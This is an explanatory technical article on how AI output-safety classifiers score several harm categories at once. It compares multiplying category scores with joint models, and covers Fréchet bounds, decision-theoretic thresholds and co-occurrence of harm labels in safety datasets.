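# Estimating the joint risk of several harms in AI output-safety classifiers: classifier chains compared with multiplying category scores

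## How safety classifiers score several harms at once

An output-safety classifier is a model that reads text written by an AI system and estimates whether the text is harmful. Operators use it to block replies before they reach the user, or to select stored conversations for a person to review. The broader term "guard model" also includes models that check users' prompts. Many guard models give text a separate score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as hate, violence or self-harm.

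Each score covers one category, but operators may also want to know how likely a reply is to be both hateful and violent, or to be harmful in any way. Multiplying the category scores is simple but gives the right answer only if the categories are independent of one another for the text in question. Classifier chains, a method from the general machine learning literature, don't require this independence because they feed the labels already assigned into the model for the next category.

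Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, a safety dataset from Nvidia, argue that deployed systems need categories because the surrounding software usually has to show the user why a request was blocked. Their dataset allows several categories per sample, since one text can be harmful in several ways. A threat against a religious group, for example, is both hateful and violent. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the guide to its Azure AI Content Safety service, gives the example of a text that is both sexual and violent. Some categories overlap by definition. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), "hate/threatening" means hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the targeted group, so every text in it also belongs to "hate". A model that can assign several categories to one text, or none, is called a multi-label classifier.

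### GLiGuard, from text to verdict

GLiGuard, a guard model that Fastino Labs published in May 2026, is a clear example of the usual arrangement. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (*GLiGuard*, 2026) built it on an encoder, a network that turns a whole text into vectors of numbers in one pass and doesn't generate text. It has 0.3 billion parameters, while the guard models they compared it with have 7 to 27 billion and generate their verdicts as text.

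GLiGuard's input is a list of labels, each preceded by a marker token, followed by the text to check. The labels include 14 harm categories, from violence and weapons to copyright violation, and one for benign text. Every position in the input can use information from every other, so the vector at the "hate" marker reflects the whole text. A small two-layer network, shared by all labels, turns each marker's vector into a number s, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−s) converts s to a score between 0 and 1. GLiGuard applies the sigmoid to each category separately, so the scores need not sum to 1, and the same text can score 0.9 for hate and 0.8 for violence. For the choice between safe and unsafe, where exactly one answer holds, it uses a softmax, which makes the scores sum to 1.

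Each category also has its own loss in training. This is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p if the category applies to the training text and −log(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the category's score. The harm-category loss is the sum of these terms.

At run time, GLiGuard assigns every category that scores at least 0.5. If no label reaches 0.5, it assigns the highest-scoring one, so it can assign a harm category with a lower score if that category outscores the benign label. Fixed rules then determine the verdict. By default, a text is unsafe if the safe/unsafe classifier flags it or the model assigns any harm category. For replies, a detected refusal changes the verdict to safe.

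Zaratiana and colleagues measured the effect of the category rule on five sets of prompts using F1, a score that rises when a classifier catches more harmful texts and falls when it raises more false alarms. Average F1 rose from 87.0 with the safe/unsafe classifier alone to 87.7 with the categories added. It rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation set. Since the rule can only add flags, that loss must come from false alarms. The average for replies stayed at 82.7. A further rule, which flags any prompt containing a recognised jailbreak strategy, lowered the prompt average to 87.3 and is off by default.

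GLiGuard does not compute the probability of a combination at any point in this procedure, and neither does Iris Content Guard, a larger classifier that the company Reflection published in November 2026. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes how the classifier produces 14 independent scores in one pass, flags an item if any score reaches 0.5, and uses the highest score as the overall score. Two categories at 0.45 each therefore don't trigger a flag, although the probability that at least one of them applies could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.90.

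The training labels add another complication. For GLiGuard, Zaratiana and colleagues describe asking GPT-4.1 to assign each unsafe sample one of the 14 harm categories. If the annotator complied, a hateful threat was labelled as either hate or violence, never both. The architecture permits several harms at once, but data like these contain no examples of that, and each score moves towards the probability that the annotator would pick that category as the main one. Ovalle and colleagues note that categories such as fraud and illegal activities often occur together, and that treating every unlabelled category on a harmful text as absent would penalise such pairs. They therefore gave each harmful text at most one explicit negative label, on an unrelated category, and left the other unlabelled categories out of the loss. This avoids teaching the model that fraud excludes illegality, but doesn't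 teach it how often the two occur together.

### Two harms in one text

Suppose a classifier gives a reply a probability of 0.20 for hate and 0.20 for violence. These are per-category risks, which the literature calls marginal probabilities. Each is the probability that the text falls in one category, regardless of the others. The risks are expressed as probabilities because the classifier reduces each text to limited information and annotators disagree about borderline cases. In this example, among 1,000 texts that the classifier cannot distinguish, 200 would be hateful and 200 would be violent.

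Suppose violence has probability 0.60 if hate is present and 0.10 if it is not. Then 120 of the 200 hateful texts and 80 of the other 800 are violent, which gives the correct total of 200. The table gives the probability of each outcome, with the figure from multiplication in brackets.

| | Violence | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.08 (0.16) | 0.20 |
| No hate | 0.08 (0.16) | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.80 |
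| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The joint risk is the probability that the text has a given combination of harms. For hate together with violence, it is 0.12. The multiplication rule estimates the joint risk by multiplying the per-category risks, which gives 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, a third of the true value.

The any-harm risk is the probability that the text falls in at least one category. From the table it is 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.28. Multiplication reaches it through the chance that neither harm is present, 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and so arrives at 0.36. This time the result is too high, and by the same 0.08. The reason is that the any-harm risk equals the two per-category risks added together minus the risk of both, so whatever multiplication takes off the overlap it adds to the total. An operator who escalates texts with a joint risk above 0.10 would miss this one, and an operator who blocks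 at an any-harm risk of 0.30 would block it wrongly. (Taking the highest score, as Iris does, gives 0.20, which is too low.)

Multiplying the scores would have been correct if the probability of violence had been 0.20 with or without hate. The two categories would then have been conditionally independent, meaning that for a given text, learning that one applies does not change the probability of the other. If it does change that probability, the categories are conditionally dependent. The dependence here is positive, so one harm makes the other more likely. If one harm made the other less likely, both errors would change sign. The two scores of 0.20 are not enough to determine which case holds, because they are consistent with any joint risk from 0 to 0.20.

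### What a shared encoder leaves out

GLiGuard's categories share an encoder and a scoring network, and the vector for each label depends on the other labels in the list as well as on the text. In one sense, the model therefore takes the relations between harms into account, since a slur in the text can raise the violence score and training on hate can improve the features used to score violence. But the encoder receives the names of the other categories, not whether they apply. The model outputs one number per category, and no output describes how the categories vary together.

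Yao, Poblenz and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to diagnose from scratch by exploiting dependencies among labels*, make the assumption explicit for a network that looks for 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays. With one sigmoid per label, the probability of a whole set of labels y given the input x is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x) × … × P(y₁₄ | x).

They write that this equation assumes that knowing one label gives no additional information about any other. They explain that designers still share parameters because features learned for one label help with the others and the model overfits less. Sharing parameters does not change the equation. Their experiments use medical images, but the algebra is the same for any input, including text.

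The loss function contains the assumption too. Adding up the binary cross-entropy terms amounts to scoring the model by the product above, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Suppose a second set of 1,000 similar texts has the same totals as the first, 200 hateful and 200 violent, but only 40 texts that are both, as multiplication predicts. For any pair of scores, the summed loss is the same on both sets, and the classifier's best output for each is 0.20 and 0.20, so more training data would not help it tell the two sets apart.

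A better encoder can help indirectly by distinguishing texts that a weaker one treats as similar. If it could pick out the 120 texts that are both hateful and violent, the classifier would give them two high scores, and multiplying high scores causes little error. Two risks of 0.99 have a product of about 0.98, and the true joint risk must lie between 0.98 and 0.99. The absolute error is also small near zero, but the relative error can be huge. Two risks of 0.01 multiply to 0.0001, while the joint risk may be as high as 0.01. The independence assumption causes the largest absolute errors in the middle of the scale, on texts that the classifier cannot label confidently.

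For the same reason, a count of how often hate and violence occur together in a dataset does not show that multiplying their scores fails. Such a count measures overall dependence, which is the correlation across all texts. Plainly hateful threats can make that correlation strong even when each text's two scores fully account for it. *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015) draws this distinction and favours models based on conditional dependence, the dependence that remains once the input is known, because the input is available at prediction time.

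### Whether published scores are probabilities

A more basic requirement for multiplying category scores is that they be probabilities, but several widely used moderation services return scores that are not.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for running AI models, returns a score of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 for each of five content categories, including hate and violence. In *Score definitions*, AWS defines this as a severity score, "a property of the content itself", and rules out reading it as the model's certainty. Multiplying a hate score of 0.4 by a violence score of 0.6 therefore gives 0.24, which is not a probability. Microsoft's Azure service also reports severity, but on a scale from 0 to 7, which is less likely to be mistaken for a probability.

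Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a confidence score between 0 and 1 that reflects the "likelihood" that the text belongs to a category. It uses two example sentences to distinguish this score from severity. "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader may find the second sentence more severe. Google also tells customers not to depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy.

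OpenAI's older documentation said that its moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a user who quoted it in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. When OpenAI released the current model, it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the scores "now more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. This is a claim about calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Moderation*, more cautiously defines a score as the model's confidence and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as the model changes. The per-category results that OpenAI published in June 2026 don't show whether the scores are calibrated, because they are areas under the precision–recall curve. That measure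 depends only on how the scores rank texts, so halving every score would not change it.

Multiplying category scores can give the wrong joint risk even if each category is well calibrated. The two scores of 0.20 in the hate and violence example are perfectly calibrated, yet their product is wrong by a factor of three. OpenAI's guide shows real output for a frame from a war film, with scores of 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. Anything that depicts graphic violence also depicts violence, so if both scores are probabilities, the joint risk is 0.38, but multiplication gives 0.32. The risk of at least one of the two harms is 0.86, but multiplication gives 0.91.

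The same output has a score of 0.0022 for threatening harassment and 0.0012 for harassment in general. These cannot both be correct probabilities, because OpenAI defines threatening harassment as a part of harassment, and a part cannot be more probable than the whole. The inconsistency matters little in practice, since both scores are tiny and the two categories do not officially support images.

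## Choosing which combined risk to estimate

Which combined risk to estimate depends on the action the operator is considering and the consequences of mistakes. An operator deciding whether to block a reply that may be harmful in any way needs the any-harm risk, while one deciding whether to escalate violent hate to a special team needs the joint risk of hate and violence. Some decisions need neither, and dependence between categories does not affect those decisions.

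The fullest account of this choice comes from medicine. *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* (Martin, Pate and colleagues, 2025) discusses clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of an illness or event. Martin and colleagues use the term "risk estimand" for the type of risk a model is meant to estimate, and note that publications often don't define it. They recommend first writing down the decision, with a value for each possible result.

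In their simplest example, a patient is deciding whether to have a CT scan for lung cancer. The patient values a scan that finds cancer at 50, a scan when there is no cancer at 5, no scan and no cancer at 10, and a missed cancer at 0. If the risk of cancer is 10%, the scan has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, compared with 0.9 × 10 = 9 for no scan, so the scan is slightly better. With these values, the scan is better whenever the risk is above 1/11, or about 9%.

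The same calculation can set moderation thresholds. Suppose an operator assigns a loss of 3 units to blocking any reply, harmful or not, and a loss of 10 to letting a harmful reply through. Blocking then has the lower expected loss whenever the any-harm risk exceeds 0.30.

### Four kinds of risk

Martin and colleagues distinguish four kinds of risk. Their examples are all medical, and the last column of the table extends the scheme to moderation.

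| Kind of risk | Medical example | Moderation decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single outcome | Lung cancer | Send a reply to the self-harm team |
| Competing outcomes | Heart disease, unless the patient first dies of something else | Intervene in a conversation that may turn to self-harm before it ends |
| Composite outcome | Ventilation, intensive care or death from COVID-19 | Block a reply that is harmful in any way |
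| Combination of outcomes | Stroke and major bleeding, together or separately | Escalate a reply that is both hateful and violent |

A decision about a single outcome requires only the per-category risk. Zaratiana and colleagues intend GLiGuard's harm categories for routing and audit logs, and OpenAI recommends category scores for similar purposes after its overall flag has given a first-pass decision. If a hate team and a violence team each receive every text above their own threshold, a text above both thresholds goes to both teams, and nobody has to estimate the joint risk.

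Outcomes compete when one can prevent another, as death from other causes prevents later heart disease. Harms within a finished text don't compete, because hateful content doesn't stop the same text from being violent. Forecasts about a conversation can involve competing outcomes, since the user may leave before the harm occurs.

A composite outcome occurs if any of its parts does, so its probability is the any-harm risk. Martin and colleagues consider a composite appropriate only when the decision is the same whichever part occurs. An operator who blocks hate but answers signs of self-harm with a helpline number therefore needs more than a single composite score. A composite of rare outcomes is more frequent than each outcome alone, so a model needs less data to predict it, which could help with rare harms too. But Martin and colleagues advise caution because a composite loses information,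 is harder to interpret and is often defined differently in different studies. Safety services also define "any harm" differently, with 13 categories at OpenAI and 14 in GLiGuard.

The fourth kind gives a separate probability for each combination of outcomes. For a drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeding, a doctor needs the probabilities of stroke alone, bleeding alone, both, and neither. Martin and colleagues call it "inappropriate" to model each outcome individually and multiply the risks. A simple alternative is to train a model to predict one combination as a single outcome. They say this can work well, but it doesn't estimate the risks of the other combinations.

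Some of OpenAI's categories combine two harms, such as "hate/threatening" and "harassment/threatening". In OpenAI's published results, the area under the precision–recall curve is 0.711 for threatening hate and 0.790 for hate in general. The gap is wider for harassment, with 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.832 for harassment in general. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that combinations are harder to detect, because the measure tends to be lower for rarer categories, and a combination can't be more common than the category that contains it.

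Such a score also estimates only the risk that its category defines. A hateful text that describes violence against somebody outside the targeted group belongs to both "hate" and "violence" but not to "hate/threatening", so the "hate/threatening" score is not the joint risk of hate and violence.

### When the per-category risks are enough

Suppose that each harm an operator lets through has a fixed cost, and that the cost of several harms is the sum of their separate costs. The expected cost of letting a text through is then

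c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₘpₘ,

where cₖ is the cost of harm k, pₖ is its per-category risk and m is the number of categories. This holds however strongly the harms depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Dependence between two harms matters when the damage they do together differs from the sum of the damage they do separately. If they do damage c₁ and c₂ separately and c₁ + c₂ + d together, the expected damage is c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + d × P(both), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of each harm. A threat against a religious group may do more damage than an insult and an unrelated threat put together, which makes d positive. If all the damage comes from one complaint or one headline, a second harm in the same text may add nothing, which makes d negative.

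The text from the earlier example has a risk of 0.20 for hate and 0.20 for violence. The true joint risk is 0.12, but multiplying the two scores gives 0.04. This example assigns a loss of 10 to each harm on its own. The table shows the expected loss from letting the text through for three possible values of the loss from both harms together.

| Cost of both harms together | Expected cost, true joint risk | Expected cost, multiplied risk |
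|---|---|---|
| 20: the costs add | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50: the combination is worse | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 10: the second harm adds nothing | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Multiplying the category scores doesn't affect the decision when the losses from the two harms add, but it can when the second harm adds no further loss. In the earlier example with the 0.30 threshold, the true any-harm risk is 0.28, but multiplication gives 0.36. If blocking the text carries a loss of 3, the operator should let it through, because the expected loss from doing so is only 2.8. Multiplication puts that expected loss at 3.6, so the operator blocks the text.

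The operator makes the opposite error when the combination is worse than the separate harms added together. Of the cost of 50, 30 is due to the combination itself. Suppose a specialist review costs 3 and prevents only that extra 30. The review is worthwhile if the joint risk exceeds 0.10. At the true risk of 0.12 it saves 3.6 on average, but at the multiplied risk of 0.04 it appears to save only 1.2, so the operator skips a review that was worth doing.

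An operator whose losses depend on which harms occur together may need only some of the joint probabilities. With 14 categories there are 16,384 possible label sets, but if the extra losses arise only from pairs of harms, the expected loss can be calculated from 14 per-category risks and 91 pairwise joint risks.

### Choosing a set of labels

Researchers usually test multi-label classifiers on the labels they assign rather than on the consequences of an action. The loss function, which scores the assigned labels against the true ones, then determines which probabilities matter. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) proves this for two common loss functions.

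Hamming loss is the fraction of categories that the classifier gets wrong. Each category's error is counted separately, so the best prediction depends only on the per-category risks and assigns every category whose risk exceeds 0.5. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) states that this is true whether or not the labels are independent.

Subset 0/1 loss is 0 if the whole label set is correct and 1 otherwise, so one wrong category is penalized as much as fourteen wrong ones. The best prediction under this loss is the most probable combination of labels, and the per-category risks alone are generally not enough to identify it.

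Suppose a text has neither harm with probability 0.40, both hate and violence with probability 0.35, and hate alone with probability 0.25. The per-category risks are then 0.60 for hate and 0.35 for violence, so predicting hate alone minimizes Hamming loss, with 37.5% of the labels wrong on average, against 47.5% for predicting neither. But hate alone is the least likely of the three outcomes, so predicting it gets both labels right only 25% of the time. Predicting neither gets both right 40% of the time, which minimizes subset 0/1 loss. Multiplying the per-category risks would wrongly make hate alone look more likely than neither, at 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 against 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26.

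Dembczyński and colleagues give two conditions, either of which ensures that choosing the likelier value for each label also gives the most probable combination. One is conditional independence, because the probability of a combination is then the product of its label probabilities, which is largest when each factor is largest. The other is that the most probable combination has a probability of at least 0.5. Each label value in it is then at least that probable, so it is also the best choice for its own category.

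The earlier hate and violence example meets the second condition, since the probability of neither harm is 0.72. Assigning no harm is best under both loss functions. Multiplication leads to the same assignment, since it puts the probability of neither harm at 0.64. An evaluation based on assigned labels would therefore miss multiplication's error on this text, even though that error reverses both the blocking and the escalation decisions.

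Where the conditions fail, a classifier suited to one loss can do badly on the other. Dembczyński and colleagues show that the prediction that minimizes Hamming loss can have a chance of an incorrect label set almost 0.5 above the minimum. When the number of categories, m, is more than three, the prediction most likely to get the whole label set right can have an excess Hamming loss approaching (m − 2)/(m + 2), or 0.75 for 14 categories. These are worst-case limits over all probability distributions and don't indicate how large the difference is on safety data.

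Two other results in their paper are relevant to moderation tools. If a tool lists the likely harms for a reviewer, sorting them by per-category risk minimises the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs, however the harms depend on each other. But per-category risks are not generally enough to maximise the F1 score of each text's label set. With m categories, that requires m² + 1 quantities from the joint distribution, or 197 for 14 categories.

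Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, find the two common losses, Hamming loss and subset 0/1 loss, too extreme. Most texts have few labels, so a classifier that never assigns any can score well on Hamming loss. With 14 categories, it gets only about 7% of the labels wrong on a text that has one harm. Subset 0/1 loss gives no credit for an almost correct answer. They propose a family of losses between the two, which gives each group of labels a weight for getting the whole group right. An evaluator could use it to reward a classifier for recognising hate and violence together, without requiring all the other categories to be correct.

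Another weakness of Hamming loss for actual moderation is that it treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad. When one is worse than the other, the threshold for a category should differ from 0.5, but the decision still needs only that category's risk. For example, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.10. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that handle text and images, already uses separate thresholds, which range from 0.10 to 0.99.

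### What the category scores can settle

Even when a decision depends on a combination, the per-category risks restrict the possible answers. A text with both harms necessarily has each of them, so the joint risk can't exceed the smaller per-category risk. Since the any-harm risk, p₁ + p₂ − P(both), can't exceed 1, the joint risk must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Together with the fact that probabilities can't be negative, this gives

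max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

max(p₁, p₂) ≤ P(either) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂).

The Fréchet bounds are the narrowest ranges for the joint risk and the any-harm risk that can be derived from the separate risks alone. For two risks of 0.20, the joint risk lies between 0 and 0.20, and the any-harm risk between 0.20 and 0.40. For example, 200 of every 1,000 texts may be hateful and 200 violent. If these are the same 200 texts, the joint and any-harm risks are both 0.20. If no text has both harms, the joint risk is 0 and the any-harm risk is 0.40.

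The bounds are sometimes enough to make the decision. Without knowing the dependence, an operator who escalates at a joint risk of 0.25 does not need to escalate this text, and one who blocks at an any-harm risk of 0.15 can block it. The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30 fall inside the ranges, so those decisions require an estimate of the joint risk. A system could compute the bounds first and use a joint model only for texts where the bounds don't determine the decision. It would still need calibrated category scores, because any error in those scores carries over to the bounds.

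The range for the any-harm risk can widen greatly as categories are added. With 14 categories at 0.05 each, it runs from 0.05 to 0.70. Multiplication gives 0.51, which looks precise but depends entirely on assuming that the categories are independent.

### Flagging on any category or on the highest score

Many systems combine category scores without multiplying them. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for its moderation service, defines the overall flag as true if any category is flagged. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a test of models that answer from retrieved documents, applies the same rule to ShieldGemma, a Google guard model. It counts ShieldGemma's verdict as unsafe if the probability for any of four policies exceeds 0.5. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses only the highest of the 12 category probabilities from DuoGuard, another guard model, as DuoGuard's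 creators recommend. If all categories share a threshold, flagging when the highest score exceeds it is the same as flagging when any score does.

The highest score is the lower Fréchet bound on the any-harm risk. Using it as the estimate means assuming that the less likely harms occur only in texts that also have the most likely one. The opposite extreme is to assume that the harms never occur together, and independence lies between the two. In the hate and violence example, the highest score is 0.08 below the true any-harm risk and multiplication is 0.08 above it. Which method gives the right decision depends on the threshold. Only the highest score does at 0.30, where the text should be let through, and only multiplication does at 0.25, where it should be blocked.

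If the scores are calibrated, the highest-score rule never blocks a text whose any-harm risk is below the threshold. Its only errors are missed texts in which several moderate risks add up. The highest score underestimates the any-harm risk by at most the sum of the other scores, so the rule works well when one score is much larger than the rest. With scores of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.01, the any-harm risk is between 0.60 and 0.63, so a joint model would improve the estimate very little. The highest score equals the any-harm risk when the categories are nested, as with violence and graphic violence.

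Operators can correct part of the shortfall by tuning the threshold on labelled texts. The highest score then has to rank the texts well, but it no longer has to be a probability. But no threshold on the highest score can separate a text with a single score of 0.45 from one with three scores of 0.45, even if the second is much more likely to be harmful.

Dependence also affects the rule's false alarms. If each of 14 category classifiers wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, the combined rule wrongly flags between 1% and 14% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. Independent errors would give 13%. An operator therefore can't use the separate error rates to work out how often the whole system will block harmless text, and has to measure that directly. For AI replies, GLiGuard's category rule raised F1 by 2.1 points on HarmBench but lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three other test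 sets, a loss that Zaratiana and colleagues attribute to false alarms.

Taking the maximum of severity levels assumes instead that the worst harm alone determines the response. Microsoft's default text filter removes content that reaches medium severity in any of four categories. It doesn't treat two low-severity harms as equivalent to one of medium severity. That may be a reasonable policy, but it depends on a judgement about how bad the harms are together, which can't be derived from any model of their statistical dependence.

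Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, also define overall harm as the maximum across four categories. Their data include few, if any, cases where the maximum would leave out a second harm. Their published counts for 1,250 prompts and the replies to them imply that none of the 854 harmful prompts and at most five of the 141 harmful replies fell into more than one category. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover each category and severity level, so these counts don't show how often harms coincide in real traffic.

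Escalating a named combination needs a different rule. Requiring both category scores to pass a threshold tends to escalate too much, because it is equivalent to applying the threshold to the smaller score, which is the upper bound on the joint risk. Two scores of 0.50 would pass a threshold of 0.50 even though the joint risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50. The rule is much more reliable at high scores. If both risks are 0.90, the joint risk must be at least 0.80.

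## Testing whether harms stay correlated once the text is known

An operator can use labelled texts to check whether two harms are conditionally independent given a classifier's scores. Published figures on how harm categories co-occur in several safety datasets measure only overall dependence.

### Correlations in published safety data

For two yes-or-no labels, the ordinary correlation coefficient takes a simple form known as phi. If a texts have both harms, b have only the first, c have only the second and d have neither, then

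φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Phi is 0 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, with 120 both hateful and violent, 80 only hateful, 80 only violent and 720 neither, it is 0.50. Researchers often add a chi-square test, which checks whether chance could explain the correlation, but on a large dataset almost any correlation is statistically significant. For example, *MoVa* (2025), a paper on moral values in text, reports a phi of only 0.24 between the labels "sanctity" and "loyalty", but a p-value with more than 1,100 zeros after the decimal point.

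For *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge question-answer pairs against 14 harm categories. The questions were meant to provoke harmful replies, and the language model Alpaca-7B wrote the answers. The category for discrimination and stereotypes correlates at 0.408 with the one for hate speech and offensive language. Ji and colleagues explain that violence also correlates with "non-violent unethical behavior" because their violence category also covers incitement and detailed instructions for crimes, which need not involve physical force.

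*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later dataset from the same university, with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 19 categories. Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. Insults also tend to occur with discrimination, and privacy violations with cybercrime. Most other pairs have low or negative correlations, which Ji, Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the categories distinguish different harms well. These correlations may also be low partly because the team generated the prompts for each category separately.

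*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts how often harms occur together in RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote. The largest overlap is between physical violence and the more severe of two levels of hate, which covers explicit calls for harm against a protected group. Self-harm and the milder level of hate overlap least with other categories. Chua and colleagues conclude that the categories are "largely independent and separable", but they mean across the dataset, not once the text is known.

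Three papers from 2026 report how often texts in their datasets have several harms. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), 35% of 16,423 unsafe samples fall into two or more of 15 categories. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports a similar share for social media posts about US elections: 60% of posts have at least one harmful label and 22% have at least two, so about 37% of the harmful posts have several. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) report a much higher share, 81% of 980 unsafe texts, but they had a language model merge short texts on related topics to produce such cases. None of these shares gives the correlation between a particular pair of harms.

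The proportion of harmless texts also affects the correlations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are hateful, 200 are violent and 40 are both, as independence predicts, so phi is 0. If a researcher drops the 640 texts that have neither harm, phi on the remaining 360 is −0.80, because any text that lacks one harm must now have the other. The effect is weaker with more than two categories, but it makes low correlations hard to interpret in collections of mostly harmful text, such as RabakBench, where 77% of the texts are unsafe.

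### Why overall correlation is the wrong measure

Dembczyński and colleagues give two examples to show that neither overall nor conditional dependence implies the other. In the first, both labels have the same probability for a given input and each is drawn separately, so they are conditionally independent. They can still be correlated overall. For example, half of the texts might have a 0.90 risk of hate and a 0.90 risk of violence, and the other half a 0.10 risk of each. Both harms would then occur in 81% of the first half and 1% of the second, or 41% of all texts, whereas multiplying the overall rates of 50% and 50% would predict 25%. Phi would be 0.64, higher than any of the correlations above, yet multiplying each text's two risks would give the right joint risk for that text.

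The second example has a single input feature with two equally common values. For one value the labels always agree, and for the other they always differ. Each label applies to half of the cases for both values, so a perfect classifier gives every case two scores of 0.50, and multiplying them gives a joint risk of 0.25. The true joint risk is 0.50 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ. Across the dataset, all four label combinations are equally common and phi is 0, so co-occurrence counts alone would not reveal that multiplication gives the wrong joint risk in every case.

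Both examples follow from a standard identity for covariance, which for two harms is the probability of both minus the product of their separate probabilities:

overall covariance = average covariance given the input + covariance between the two per-category risks.

The first term on the right is the average error of the multiplication rule. The second is positive when texts with a high risk of one harm tend to have a high risk of the other, and it causes no error. In the first example, the overall covariance of 0.16 comes entirely from the second term. In the second example, the second term is 0, and the errors of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel out. The 0.408 in BeaverTails mixes the two terms, and separating them requires a classifier's scores for the same texts.

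Park and Read (2025), in *Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data*, call it a common misconception that correlated labels require a joint model. For example, the labels "quiet-still" and "relaxing-calm" have a correlation of 0.30 in a dataset of 593 music clips. Touw and van de Velden (2024), in *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification*, found that the first label had a weakly negative effect on the second once their model included the clip's rhythm and timbre. They still found some conditional dependence in the dataset as a whole.

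### Where conditional dependence comes from

Dembczyński and colleagues describe each label as the result of a fixed rule applied to the input, plus an error that sometimes flips it. Similar rules make labels correlate across the dataset, but the paper proves that labels are conditionally dependent exactly when their errors are. Suppose the rules assign both labels to a text, and each label has a 10% chance of flipping. If the flips are independent, the text has both labels with probability 0.81 and neither with probability 0.01. If one shared error flips both labels, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The per-category risks are 0.90 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the errors are shared.

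In safety data, the category definitions can make errors in different categories correlated. For example, RabakBench's severe level of hate includes calls to burn down a temple. An annotator who can't tell whether such a remark is a joke is unsure about both hate and violence, and will probably decide both the same way. The correlation is strongest where one category is part of another, as with OpenAI's "hate/threatening" and "hate".

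Definitions can also produce negative dependence. Under RabakBench's labelling instructions, annotators choose only the more severe level when a text meets the criteria for both levels of hate. A classifier might reasonably give each level a score of 0.40, and multiplying them would give a joint risk of 0.16 for a combination that can't occur under the instructions. A dataset whose annotators had to choose one main harm, like the training data for GLiGuard, has the same problem for every pair of categories.

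Differences in annotator strictness can make labels for unrelated harms positively dependent. Suppose a third of annotators are strict and, on a borderline text, would mark hate and violence with probability 0.60 each, deciding on each separately. The other two thirds would mark neither. For an annotator picked at random, the risk is 0.20 for each category, and the probability of both labels is one third of 0.36, or 0.12. These are the numbers in the earlier hate and violence example, where multiplying the category risks gives 0.04.

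In the smaller release of BeaverTails, which has about 30,000 pairs, one crowdworker labelled each pair, so differences in strictness between crowdworkers directly affect the labels. The larger release averages 3.34 annotations per pair, and crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe 82% of the time. Ji and colleagues also mention inconsistent human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, although they combined human and AI annotation to improve consistency. Differences in strictness should matter less in RabakBench, because the same three models labelled every text.

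Researchers can test for this effect directly when several people have annotated each text. Among texts with similar scores, they can compare one annotator's hate label with the same annotator's violence label, and then with a different annotator's violence label. If the labels correlate only when they come from the same person, the likely cause is how strict each annotator is. Whether to model that correlation depends on what the operator wants to predict. The correlation is real if the target is the verdict of a randomly chosen reviewer, but if the target is the correct application of a written policy, a joint model trained on these labels would learn the annotators' habits.

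A classifier can also leave two harms correlated by missing a cue relevant to both. In the earlier example, the 120 texts with both harms might threaten a minority with a coded phrase that the classifier doesn't detect. A reader who understood the phrase would have no doubt about either label.

Whether harms stay correlated "once the text is known" can depend on whether that phrase refers to the full text or to what the classifier extracts from it. If the full text determines every label, each label has a probability of 0 or 1 given that text, so the labels are conditionally independent and multiplying their probabilities gives the correct joint probability. But the operator has only the scores, and the two harms may be strongly dependent given those scores.

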